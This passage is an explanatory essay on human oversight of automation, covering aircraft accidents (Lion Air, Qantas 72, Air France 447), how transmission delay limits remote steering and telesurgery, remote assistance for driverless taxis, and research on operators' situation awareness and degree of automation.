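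The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the evening before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta. So the override could work, but only if the crew recognised that they needed it and used it before the aircraft was going too fast.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down. One of its three air data units had begun to send false spikes in the angle of attack. As a safeguard, when the flight computers detected a spike, they used the last good value instead of new readings for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, they could process it as a valid reading. This happened on the flight to Perth, and the computers lowered the nose as if the aircraft were about to stall.

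The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, and at first nothing happened. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling, and 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to a nearby airfield.

| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 | Qantas 72 |
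|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One sensor read about 21 degrees too high | One sensor failed just after take-off | One of three units sent brief false spikes |
| Machine's action | Lowered the nose again and again | Lowered the nose three times | Lowered the nose twice, briefly |
| Crew's response | Countered it but did not cut the power | Cut the power, then apparently restored it | Pulled back, with no effect at first |
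| Time available | Crashed about 11 minutes after take-off | Crashed about 6 minutes after take-off | Under 2 seconds to prevent the first pitch-down, ample height to recover |

Australian investigators found that this flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A pilot on an aircraft with Boeing's softer limits might have been able to hold the nose up by force. But a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to respond, and by then people are already leaving their seats.

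### What the better systems have in common

Auto GCAS and the better emergency brakes wait until the person has almost no time left to avoid the danger, which is usually plain by then. But this also leaves very little time for a person who disagrees with the action to stop it. The later a machine acts, the less a veto protects its users from a mistake and the more they depend on reliable sensors.

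When the sensors are wrong, a brief automatic intervention does less damage than a prolonged or repeated one. The false command on Qantas 72 ended within two seconds, and the crew had thousands of feet to recover. MCAS activated repeatedly, so each activation could add to the effect of the last. A car that brakes by mistake for half a second loses some speed, but a truck that brakes to a standstill in a traffic lane forces the driver behind it to avoid a collision.

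Telling people how the machine can limit or overrule them helps them recognise when it does so and use the override, which the first MAX crew could not do. It also lets them accept the machine's rule beforehand, which is the only part an unconscious pilot can play in an automatic recovery. Many car owners know less about their automatic emergency braking than F-16 pilots know about Auto GCAS. This makes little difference to the outcome for a sleepy driver, but a driver who plans to swerve needs to know how to interrupt the braking.

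An override has to respond to an action people will take under pressure. When an aircraft's nose drops, the pilot pulls back on the controls, and a driver who wants to avoid an obstacle turns the wheel. A cut-off switch is a poor substitute when other alarms are sounding, because people have to identify the right fault and then remember the switch.

Boeing addressed each of these weaknesses before the 737 MAX returned to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot who doesn't know what is causing the problem can still hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Pilots now learn about MCAS in the simulator.

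## Remote control with delay

An override only works if the command reaches the machine in time. People operate undersea arms, surgical robots, cars and military drones from another building or country, which delays both the images they receive and the commands they send. This delay is a nuisance in slow tasks, but it forces the operator to leave part of a fast action to the machine.

### How delay limits steering

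People adapt to whatever they are steering. A pilot anticipates more with a sluggish aircraft and less with a lively one, so pilot and aircraft together correct errors in much the same way. McRuer and Krendel, in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a 1974 report for NATO, describe this pattern, which engineers call the crossover model:

Y_h Y_p = ω_c e^(−jωτ) / jω

Here Y_h is the person's response to an error that oscillates at frequency ω, Y_p is the machine's response to the person, and j is the square root of −1. The crossover frequency ω_c measures how vigorously the person corrects. The delay τ includes muscle lag, as *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) notes, and any transmission delay. The machine returns to its course at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier. Engineers call this an integrator with a delay.

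Such a system becomes unstable if the person corrects too vigorously. Relative to the error, the correction has a strength of ω_c/ω, which falls to 1 when ω equals ω_c. It lags behind the error by a quarter of a cycle (π/2) because of the integrator, and by another ωτ because of the delay. If the total lag reaches half a cycle (π) while the strength is still at least 1, each correction arrives when the error has changed sides, and makes it larger. A lecture on aircraft control from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general rule that the strength must drop below 1 before the lag reaches half a cycle. For this model, that means

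π/2 + ω_cτ < π, so ω_c < π/(2τ)

Right at this limit, an error would swing back and forth forever. Engineers often keep a safety margin of 45 degrees, or π/4, which gives

ω_c = π/(4τ)

The lecture gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as the typical delay of a human pilot. With a delay τ of 0.2 seconds, the crossover frequency ω_c is about 3.9 radians per second. If a remote link adds a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds, τ rises to 0.7 seconds and ω_c falls to about 1.1 radians per second.

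Suppose a gust pushes a car 10 centimetres off course. At 3.9 radians per second, the driver starts to bring it back at 39 centimetres per second. The car moves 8 of the 10 centimetres before the driver's steering begins to respond to that movement. With the extra half second of delay, a remote driver who steered just as vigorously would move the car 27 centimetres in that time, leaving it 17 centimetres off on the other side. The next correction would be larger. To keep the same stability margin, the remote driver has to start at 11 centimetres per second.

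| Delay added by the link, round trip | Stability limit for ω_c | ω_c with a 45-degree margin | Length of one full swing at that ω_c | Distance covered in that time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 rad/s | 3.9 rad/s | 1.6 s | 22 m |
| 50 ms | 6.3 rad/s | 3.1 rad/s | 2.0 s | 28 m |
| 150 ms | 4.5 rad/s | 2.2 rad/s | 2.8 s | 39 m |
| 300 ms | 3.1 rad/s | 1.6 rad/s | 4.0 s | 56 m |
| 500 ms | 2.2 rad/s | 1.1 rad/s | 5.6 s | 78 m |

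Steering helps only against disturbances that last longer than roughly one such swing. The model covers errors that people could not foresee. A remote driver who sees a bend coming can start turning early, so delay does the most harm when a tyre slips or another road user does something unexpected.

Pilots on board an aircraft can have the same problem. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive late and amplify the oscillation they are meant to damp. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* treats this as an interaction between pilot and aircraft rather than just bad flying. The Space Shuttle made four free test landings without this problem, but on the fifth, in 1977, it began to oscillate near touchdown. NASA then had two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer fly a simulator. The oscillations appeared when the simulator's delay was about the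 same as the Shuttle's, became more frequent with more delay, and disappeared with less.

During that landing, the pilot moved the hand controller back and forth at 3 to 3.5 radians per second. In the crossover model, an oscillation at this frequency corresponds to a total delay of about half a second. The pilot also commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could, so delay was not the only cause of the oscillation.

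### Moving and waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) asked people to grasp a small block with a remote gripper. The delay was up to 3.2 seconds, far too long for continuous steering, yet people could still do the task. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being taught. They made a movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one.

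This strategy cannot cause an oscillation, because the operator sees the effect of each correction before making another. The price is time. In simplified form, the task takes

T = T₀ + N(t_r + t_d)

where T₀ is the time without delay, N is the number of waits, t_r is the operator's reaction time and t_d is the delay. A task that takes 6 seconds without delay and needs four waits takes 19.6 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2. Ferrell could predict the times accurately from data recorded without any delay.

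The habit of moving and then pausing is hard to suppress. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later study motivated by telesurgery, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to do this again, and the researchers had to impose a pace and a time limit to stop them.

An operator who moves and waits has already given up some control, because nobody corrects the arm while it is moving. If a computer beside the arm could also finish the grasp by itself, the operator would need one wait instead of four, and by the formula the task would take 9.4 seconds. Sheridan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried this in the 1960s by letting operators call up small automatic routines at the remote end. They found some advantage when the task was hard to control directly. Their work led to supervisory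 control and to the undersea arm that could take a nut off a bolt.

Moving and waiting works only if nothing important changes during the wait. A block will stay on a table for three seconds, but a pedestrian may step off the pavement in that time. The delay also moves the point of no return earlier. Someone who needs 200 milliseconds to cancel their own movement needs 700 to cancel a remote one over a link with a 500-millisecond round trip. If something goes wrong less than 700 milliseconds before the movement finishes, only a machine at the remote end can stop it in time.

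### Steering a forecast

A predictive display hides part of the delay. A computer at the operator's end predicts how the remote machine will respond to each command and immediately draws the result, often as an outline over the delayed camera picture. The operator steers the outline, and the real machine follows after the delay.

Engineers use the same idea inside controllers. A Smith predictor feeds back

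y_m(t) + [y(t − t_d) − y_m(t − t_d)]

where y is the machine's real position, y_m is the position in the computer's model and t_d is the delay. If the model is perfect, the bracket is zero and the operator feels no delay from the link. In the example above, ω_c would return from 1.1 to 3.9 radians per second. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) lists such predictors among the remedies for systems that send forces back to the operator's hand, which even a small delay can make unstable.

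The operator then directly controls a forecast of the machine's position. The forecast can be very accurate for the machine itself, because the computer knows the commands and how the machine responds to them, but it cannot include a child who steps into the road after the last picture was taken. If the picture is 250 milliseconds old and the command takes another 250 to arrive, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between the moment the picture was taken and the moment the command arrives. The outline can show the car's position correctly even when the car is about to hit someone who is not in the picture.

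In teleprogramming, the operator works in a simulation, and a computer turns their movements into instructions for a distant robot, such as to move until it touches a surface. When the robot meets something the simulation did not contain, it sends back data and the simulation resets to the point of the error. Because the operator has only chosen what the robot should do if the simulation is right, and will not learn of an error in time to respond, someone has to decide in advance what the robot does when the simulation is wrong.

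### Surgeons at a distance

In remote surgery, or telesurgery, the surgeon moves handles at a console and robotic instruments copy the movements inside the patient. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 72 patients having robotic prostate or kidney surgery at five Chinese hospitals to a surgeon on site or one 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. The success rate was 2 percentage points higher with remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. This met the researchers' standard for judging remote surgery no worse, which allowed a success rate up to 10 points lower. The surgical teams judged success themselves, though by criteria set beforehand.

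The average round trip over the network took 20.1 to 47.5 milliseconds. If 47.5 milliseconds are added to a human delay of 200 milliseconds, the crossover model predicts that a surgeon would have to correct about a fifth less strongly. Cameras, computers and screens add further delay. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists six earlier operations with the same model of robot over 3,000 kilometres, in which the total delay was about 171 milliseconds. Those operations used a 5G mobile network instead of dedicated lines, so the delays are not directly comparable.

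Surgeons have long operated remotely with delays of roughly 150 milliseconds. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* gives a delay of 155 milliseconds for the first transatlantic gallbladder removal, and 135 to 140 for a Canadian series of 21 operations published in 2003. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average of 164 milliseconds for operations between Asia and the Middle East, in which the local surgeon never had to take over. During a delay of that length, an instrument moving at 2 centimetres per second travels about 3 millimetres. Surgeons can reduce that distance by working more slowly near a blood vessel, whereas drivers in traffic often can't slow down.

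These results come from experienced surgeons and carefully prepared links. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, ask whether the delays clinicians now call tolerable are too long. The trial cannot settle this because it did not vary the delay. To prepare for a failure, the teams had a second surgeon in the operating room with a console who could take over quickly. The remote surgeon chose the goal, the path and when to stop, but the patient's safety did not depend on a stop command crossing the country.

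### Driving a car from a desk

A remote driver has less time to react than a surgeon, and no colleague in the vehicle can take over. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a small robot with six different delays. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers call this range the critical threshold and interpret the lower speed as a deliberate attempt to keep control. The study's statistics imply that only ten people took part, so it could easily have missed smaller losses at shorter delays. The crossover model predicts a gradual decline with no threshold.

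In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do for driverless vehicles. Most replied that staff cannot drive them. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, only provide information and advice. Tesla, however, replied that its staff may steer a robotaxi as a last resort, for example to move one that has stopped in a dangerous place. They can take over only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h).

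Tesla did not state its delay, but the speed limit reduces the harm it can do. In 300 milliseconds, a car covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 16 km/h. The remote driver can also move and wait, as Ferrell's operators did, because the car can stop between movements.

A new California law distinguishes remote drivers from staff who give guidance or send commands without taking direct control. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that remote drivers must be based in the United States and hold an American driving licence. The rules take effect in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

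The two jobs are not always easy to tell apart. Waymo told the senator that it has never used remote driving on its robotaxis. But it has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Advising a driverless taxi

Waymo's remote staff normally answer questions from the car's software, such as whether a road is closed, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waits while they answer, and it can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. About 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

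A one-way delay of 250 milliseconds means a round trip of about 500 milliseconds, the same as in the steering example, so a person steering over that link would be limited to about 1.1 radians per second. When the person gives advice instead, the link causes only a small part of the delay, since Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds".

Delays vary widely among the other companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds for May Mobility and 200 milliseconds for Nuro. Motional's pictures take 300 milliseconds to reach its staff, and the staff's answers take 80 milliseconds to get back. The longest delay May Mobility reported was 500 milliseconds, and Zoox's was 333 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of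 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no standard for remote advice. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

| | Remote surgery | Tesla's remote driving | Driverless taxi with remote advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20–48 ms over the network in the randomised trial, about 135–197 ms in other operations | Not stated | Typically 100–300 ms one way, plus seconds for the answer at Waymo |
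| Who chooses the goal | Surgeon | Remote driver, for a short recovery | Passenger, with staff sometimes choosing where to pull over |
| Who chooses the path | Surgeon | Remote driver | Car, sometimes from a suggestion |
| Who chooses when to stop | Surgeon, or the local surgeon after taking over | Remote driver, after the delay | Car in an emergency, staff sometimes when there is time |

A collision in Santa Monica shows how an automated car and a remote agent divide the work in an emergency. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked without the agent's involvement but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the agent, who was in Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

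### When approval is a decision

A Motional car that meets an unusual obstruction can stop and send a proposed plan to the company's staff. The staff can approve the plan or suggest another, and the car checks its surroundings again before moving. For example, the plan might be to cross the centre line to pass a broken-down lorry. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the person studies it for three seconds, and the answer takes 250 milliseconds to return, the picture is 3.5 seconds old when the car receives the answer. The lorry will still be there, but an oncoming car at 50 km/h will have moved 49 metres.

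Even someone who watches live video until the last moment cannot react to the newest events. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way and 400 milliseconds for the person to respond, their answer reaches the car 0.9 seconds after the events it is based on, and an oncoming car covers about 12 metres in that time. The person can decide that passing the lorry is a sensible plan, because the relevant facts change slowly, but the automated car has to decide whether to go at a given moment. Remote approval is therefore a decision about the plan, provided the person understands what the car will do and could have rejected it.

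A short deadline can take away a remote operator's control over the decision. If the car would proceed unless someone objected within one second, the link's delay would use up half of that time. The remaining 500 milliseconds are about enough to choose between two keys in a laboratory, with no time to study a street, so whoever set the default would have decided what happens. Even without a deadline, staff may hurry because Waymo measures their handling time as well as their accuracy.

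Some answers from remote staff do not affect what the car does. Waymo states that its cars resolve the vast majority of the queries they send before an agent replies. After a collision, its software prompts staff to confirm what happened, but is designed to pull the car over whether or not they do. By the counterfactual test from shared control, a person who gives such an answer has no power over the outcome, however carefully they considered it.

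A remote agent's one-word answer can also affect what a car does. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin in January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

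The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent saw outdated information. An ordinary delay of a few hundred milliseconds seems an unlikely explanation, because the signals were active both when the car stopped and when it set off again. The office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that its sensors show to be blocked, but this car had sent the agent a question about the signals, so its software may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

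The agent did not choose the route or when to set off and, strictly speaking, only answered a question of fact. But the car had stopped and drove on after the answer, so a "Yes" would probably have kept it waiting. If the agent knew this, answering "No" amounted to giving permission to pass, but if the agent thought the question was only about a picture, the decision to pass came from the rule that turned the answer into a movement. A prompt that asked "May the car pass this bus?" would have made clear what the agent was deciding.

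## How people lose track of a system they only monitor

The remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus had not driven up to it. People who supervise automation from a cockpit or control room can be almost as badly placed to judge a situation, even though the instruments are in front of them the whole time. They lose situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot who sees the altitude rising has reached the first level, one who realises that the aircraft is losing speed as it climbs has reached the second, and one who expects a stall within a minute has reached the third. People without this awareness have little reason to use a veto.

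### How attention, understanding and skill fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. About 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed the subject and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

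People lose track of a system partly because their attention fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but this fails because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

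Even people who keep watching may understand less than people who act. People remember what they produced themselves better than what they saw, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who controls a process by hand also remembers recent decisions and expects certain results from them. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds starts without that knowledge.

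Automation can also remove the feedback that would reveal a fault. If an engine gradually loses power, a driver has to press the accelerator harder and harder to keep the same speed. Cruise control opens the throttle instead, so the driver may notice nothing until the throttle is fully open and the car slows down. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Complacency means not checking a system because it has been reliable. Wickens uses a model in which four things determine how likely a person is to look at a display:

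chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, effort is what it takes to look there, expectancy is how likely the person thinks the display is to show something new, and value is how much that would matter. Months without a fault lower the expectancy, even if a fault would matter as much as ever. By this account, it makes sense for a busy person to look less often at something that rarely changes, so complacent people are not necessarily lazy. In Wickens's example, the crew of the China Airlines 747 that rolled over in 1985 failed to monitor the engine thrust.

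Someone can watch closely and still be wrong about which mode the automation is in. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, according to slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 820 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down four times as fast as the crew intended.

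Finally, manual skill fades without use. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only monitoring, operators may have lost their sense of when and how strongly to correct. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. They also usually have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

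### Automating the choice or its execution

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how much passive processing matters. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, until the system failed. They took longer to decide after the failure in the conditions where they had low situation awareness. They lost less awareness when they kept more control over the decisions. Perceived workload did not differ reliably between levels of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris conclude that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

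Endsley and Kaber divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people controlled a changing simulated process at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

- Automating the implementation improved performance most while the system worked. However, people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been implementing the actions themselves.
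- Automating the selection improved performance only slightly, but people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness.
- When person and computer generated the options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone.

The second result doesn't fit well with the theory of passive processing, since people who no longer selected the actions knew more about the situation. They may have used the time they saved to look around. The two findings also suggest that awareness and the ability to take over don't always go together, because someone may understand a process well and still be out of practice at controlling it.

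For fast actions, the first result matters more. An electronic brake or a muscle stimulator automates implementation, and people in this experiment were least able to recover when implementation was automated. But the experiment involved complex decisions in a continuing task, whereas a half-second movement is over before anyone could recover from a failure. The harm would have to show up later, when the person had to act without the device.

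### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation (DOA). Its idea, the lumberjack effect, is that the more a machine does, the more it should help while it works and the worse people should cope when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

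Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and treated two results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (C − D) / n

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and n is the number of all pairs. Three levels of automation make three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two of them and falls in the third, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

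| Result as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in normal operation is well supported. The loss after a failure is less certain, and the loss of awareness only just reached significance. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change significantly in four and rose in two, including the one by Endsley and Kaber. Since τ measures only order, it does not show whether people coped slightly worse or disastrously.

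The amount of damage each failure adds matters because failures are rare. Suppose automation saves 1 unit of damage each time it works and adds 50 each time it fails. It is worth having if it fails less than once in 51 uses. If a failure adds 5,000 units, the limit is about one in 5,000. The meta-analysis cannot supply these numbers.

The researchers also claimed that there is a critical boundary between machines that analyse information and machines that select actions. In the six experiments that compared machines on both sides of this boundary, the average τ was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over is a serious concern.

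This boundary would matter a great deal for deciding what a person can hand over, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after taking over, and both came from one research group, which included two of the meta-analysts. The meta-analysts also looked for the boundary after seeing the data. Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which was not among the six, suggests that automating the implementation is more dangerous. A cautious designer could conclude from both studies that people should keep doing some of the work, without assuming that choosing is what protects them.

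### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Most participants in these experiments were students who had recently learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else. One of those four tested air traffic controllers and measured every outcome in the table, and its τ was zero for all of them. But a τ of zero here only means that no difference was statistically significant, which is likely in a small experiment even if the trade-off is real.

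For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

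Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that did not close. The procedure system kept working, and a system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to one. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings were important, but a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. Crews did rate themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased, as the theory predicts.

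The objection about the valve is correct about the lumberjack effect. But many people also worry that automation makes operators worse at noticing faults in the plant underneath, and Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that a procedure aid that keeps working has little or no such effect on trained crews.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test professional crews in a realistic simulator, vary the degree of automation, and make the automation fail. For example, the procedure system could recommend a wrong step after weeks of correct ones. The researchers would have to measure routine performance and recovery on the same task, and ask crews what the current values are and which ones matter. Tracking where people look would help separate complacency from poor understanding.

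Such an experiment needs many crews because a crew can be surprised by a first failure only once. Comparing two groups with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes roughly

n = 16 / d²

crews in each group. For half a standard deviation, that is 64 crews per group, which no single plant could provide. Laboratories would have to run the same scenario and pool their results, and state beforehand how small a difference they would count as no trade-off.

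### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority. The co-pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the other was 37 and had 6,547.

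Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose, and the stall warning sounds briefly |
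| 11 s | His colleague says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 60 s | The right-hand and standby displays are correct too |
| 97 s | The captain returns as the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 100 s | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
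| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft would have stayed nearly level without any large movement of the controls. Instead, the pilot flying moved the sidestick rapidly from side to side to stop the wings rocking, and also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. It could only do this by giving up speed:

v² = v₀² − 2gh

An aircraft that climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres) from a speed of 240 metres per second slows to about 199 metres per second if thrust just balances drag. The aircraft in fact lost more speed than this, because its thrust was lower than level flight required.

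His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. When the stall warning sounded, he applied full thrust and raised the nose again, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. When it had fallen to about 35,000 feet, the wing was meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. For the rest of the flight, the angle stayed above 35 degrees whenever the sensors could measure it. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall, and everyone on board died.

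The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The BEA says crews are expected to respond to such a warning within a few seconds by lowering the nose. Lowering the nose would still have worked shortly after the warning began. About a minute later, when the aircraft had fallen to 31,500 feet, only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered.

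### What the crash says about awareness, displays, training and sidesticks

The pilot flying took control at once, and within 11 seconds the crew had correctly identified that the speed readings were missing, so the accident is a poor example of falling vigilance. The crew lacked the second and third levels of awareness, since neither pilot foresaw that the climb would end in a stall. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the stall warning, and later said he had the impression "we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

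The displays made the situation harder to understand. No message on the central screen identified the loss of airspeed data as the cause of the other failures. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then reappeared, showing a command to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The colleague also switched the right-hand display to another data source, not knowing that the original source was about to recover, so the pilot flying saw the wrong speed for longer.

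The stall warning gave misleading feedback. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, which switched the warning off. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. To someone who did not know about the 60-knot cutoff, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall.

Training had not prepared the crew either. Both co-pilots had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they expected the warning. Neither had experience of flying by hand at high altitude. All three pilots had practised a loss of reliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, and the pilot flying had done so only four months before the accident. But in the simulator the displayed speeds disagreed without the many alarms that the crew faced in the accident. Other crews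 had also doubted the stall warning in similar incidents, so the failing was not unique to this crew.

Control passed between the pilots in a confused way, and critics often blame the sidesticks. Unlike the linked columns on most Boeing aircraft, they move independently, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. After 92 seconds, the colleague took priority for his own stick, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. Later they both moved their sticks at once. With linked controls, the colleague would have felt the other pilot pulling and might have objected sooner. But he had already noticed the climb from his instruments and asked for a descent, and he apparently did not recognise the stall, so the accident doesn't show that linked sticks would have saved the aircraft. Comparing crews in a simulator with linked and unlinked sticks would be a better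 test.

### Better displays, changing roles and practice

Wickens argues that a transparent display, which shows what the automation is doing and the data it uses, can reduce the harm from a failure without reducing the benefit of automation. His evidence is a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience, who used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought two aircraft too close together. Half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. Participants without this display did much worse at this first failure than when the aid was right. The display prevented much of that drop in performance and also improved situation awareness.

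However, the side view also gave participants a picture of the vertical positions that the others did not have, so part of the gain may have come from better information rather than from the explanation of the aid. Participants could also consider the advice before accepting it. An explanation on a screen can't help a driver whose car brakes before they can read it, though it might help if they study it beforehand.

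Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does over time, for example by handing control back at intervals to keep the person involved. In the thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people controlled a simulated process while also monitoring a gauge. The automation worked for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100% of the time, at one of five levels. The percentage of time had little effect on awareness or on control of the process compared with the level of automation, but it was the main influence on perceived workload and on the monitoring task. On this evidence, alternating control between person and machine is better at managing workload than at keeping people aware. Bainbridge notes that people need time to switch between monitoring and controlling, and must know which tasks the computer is doing.

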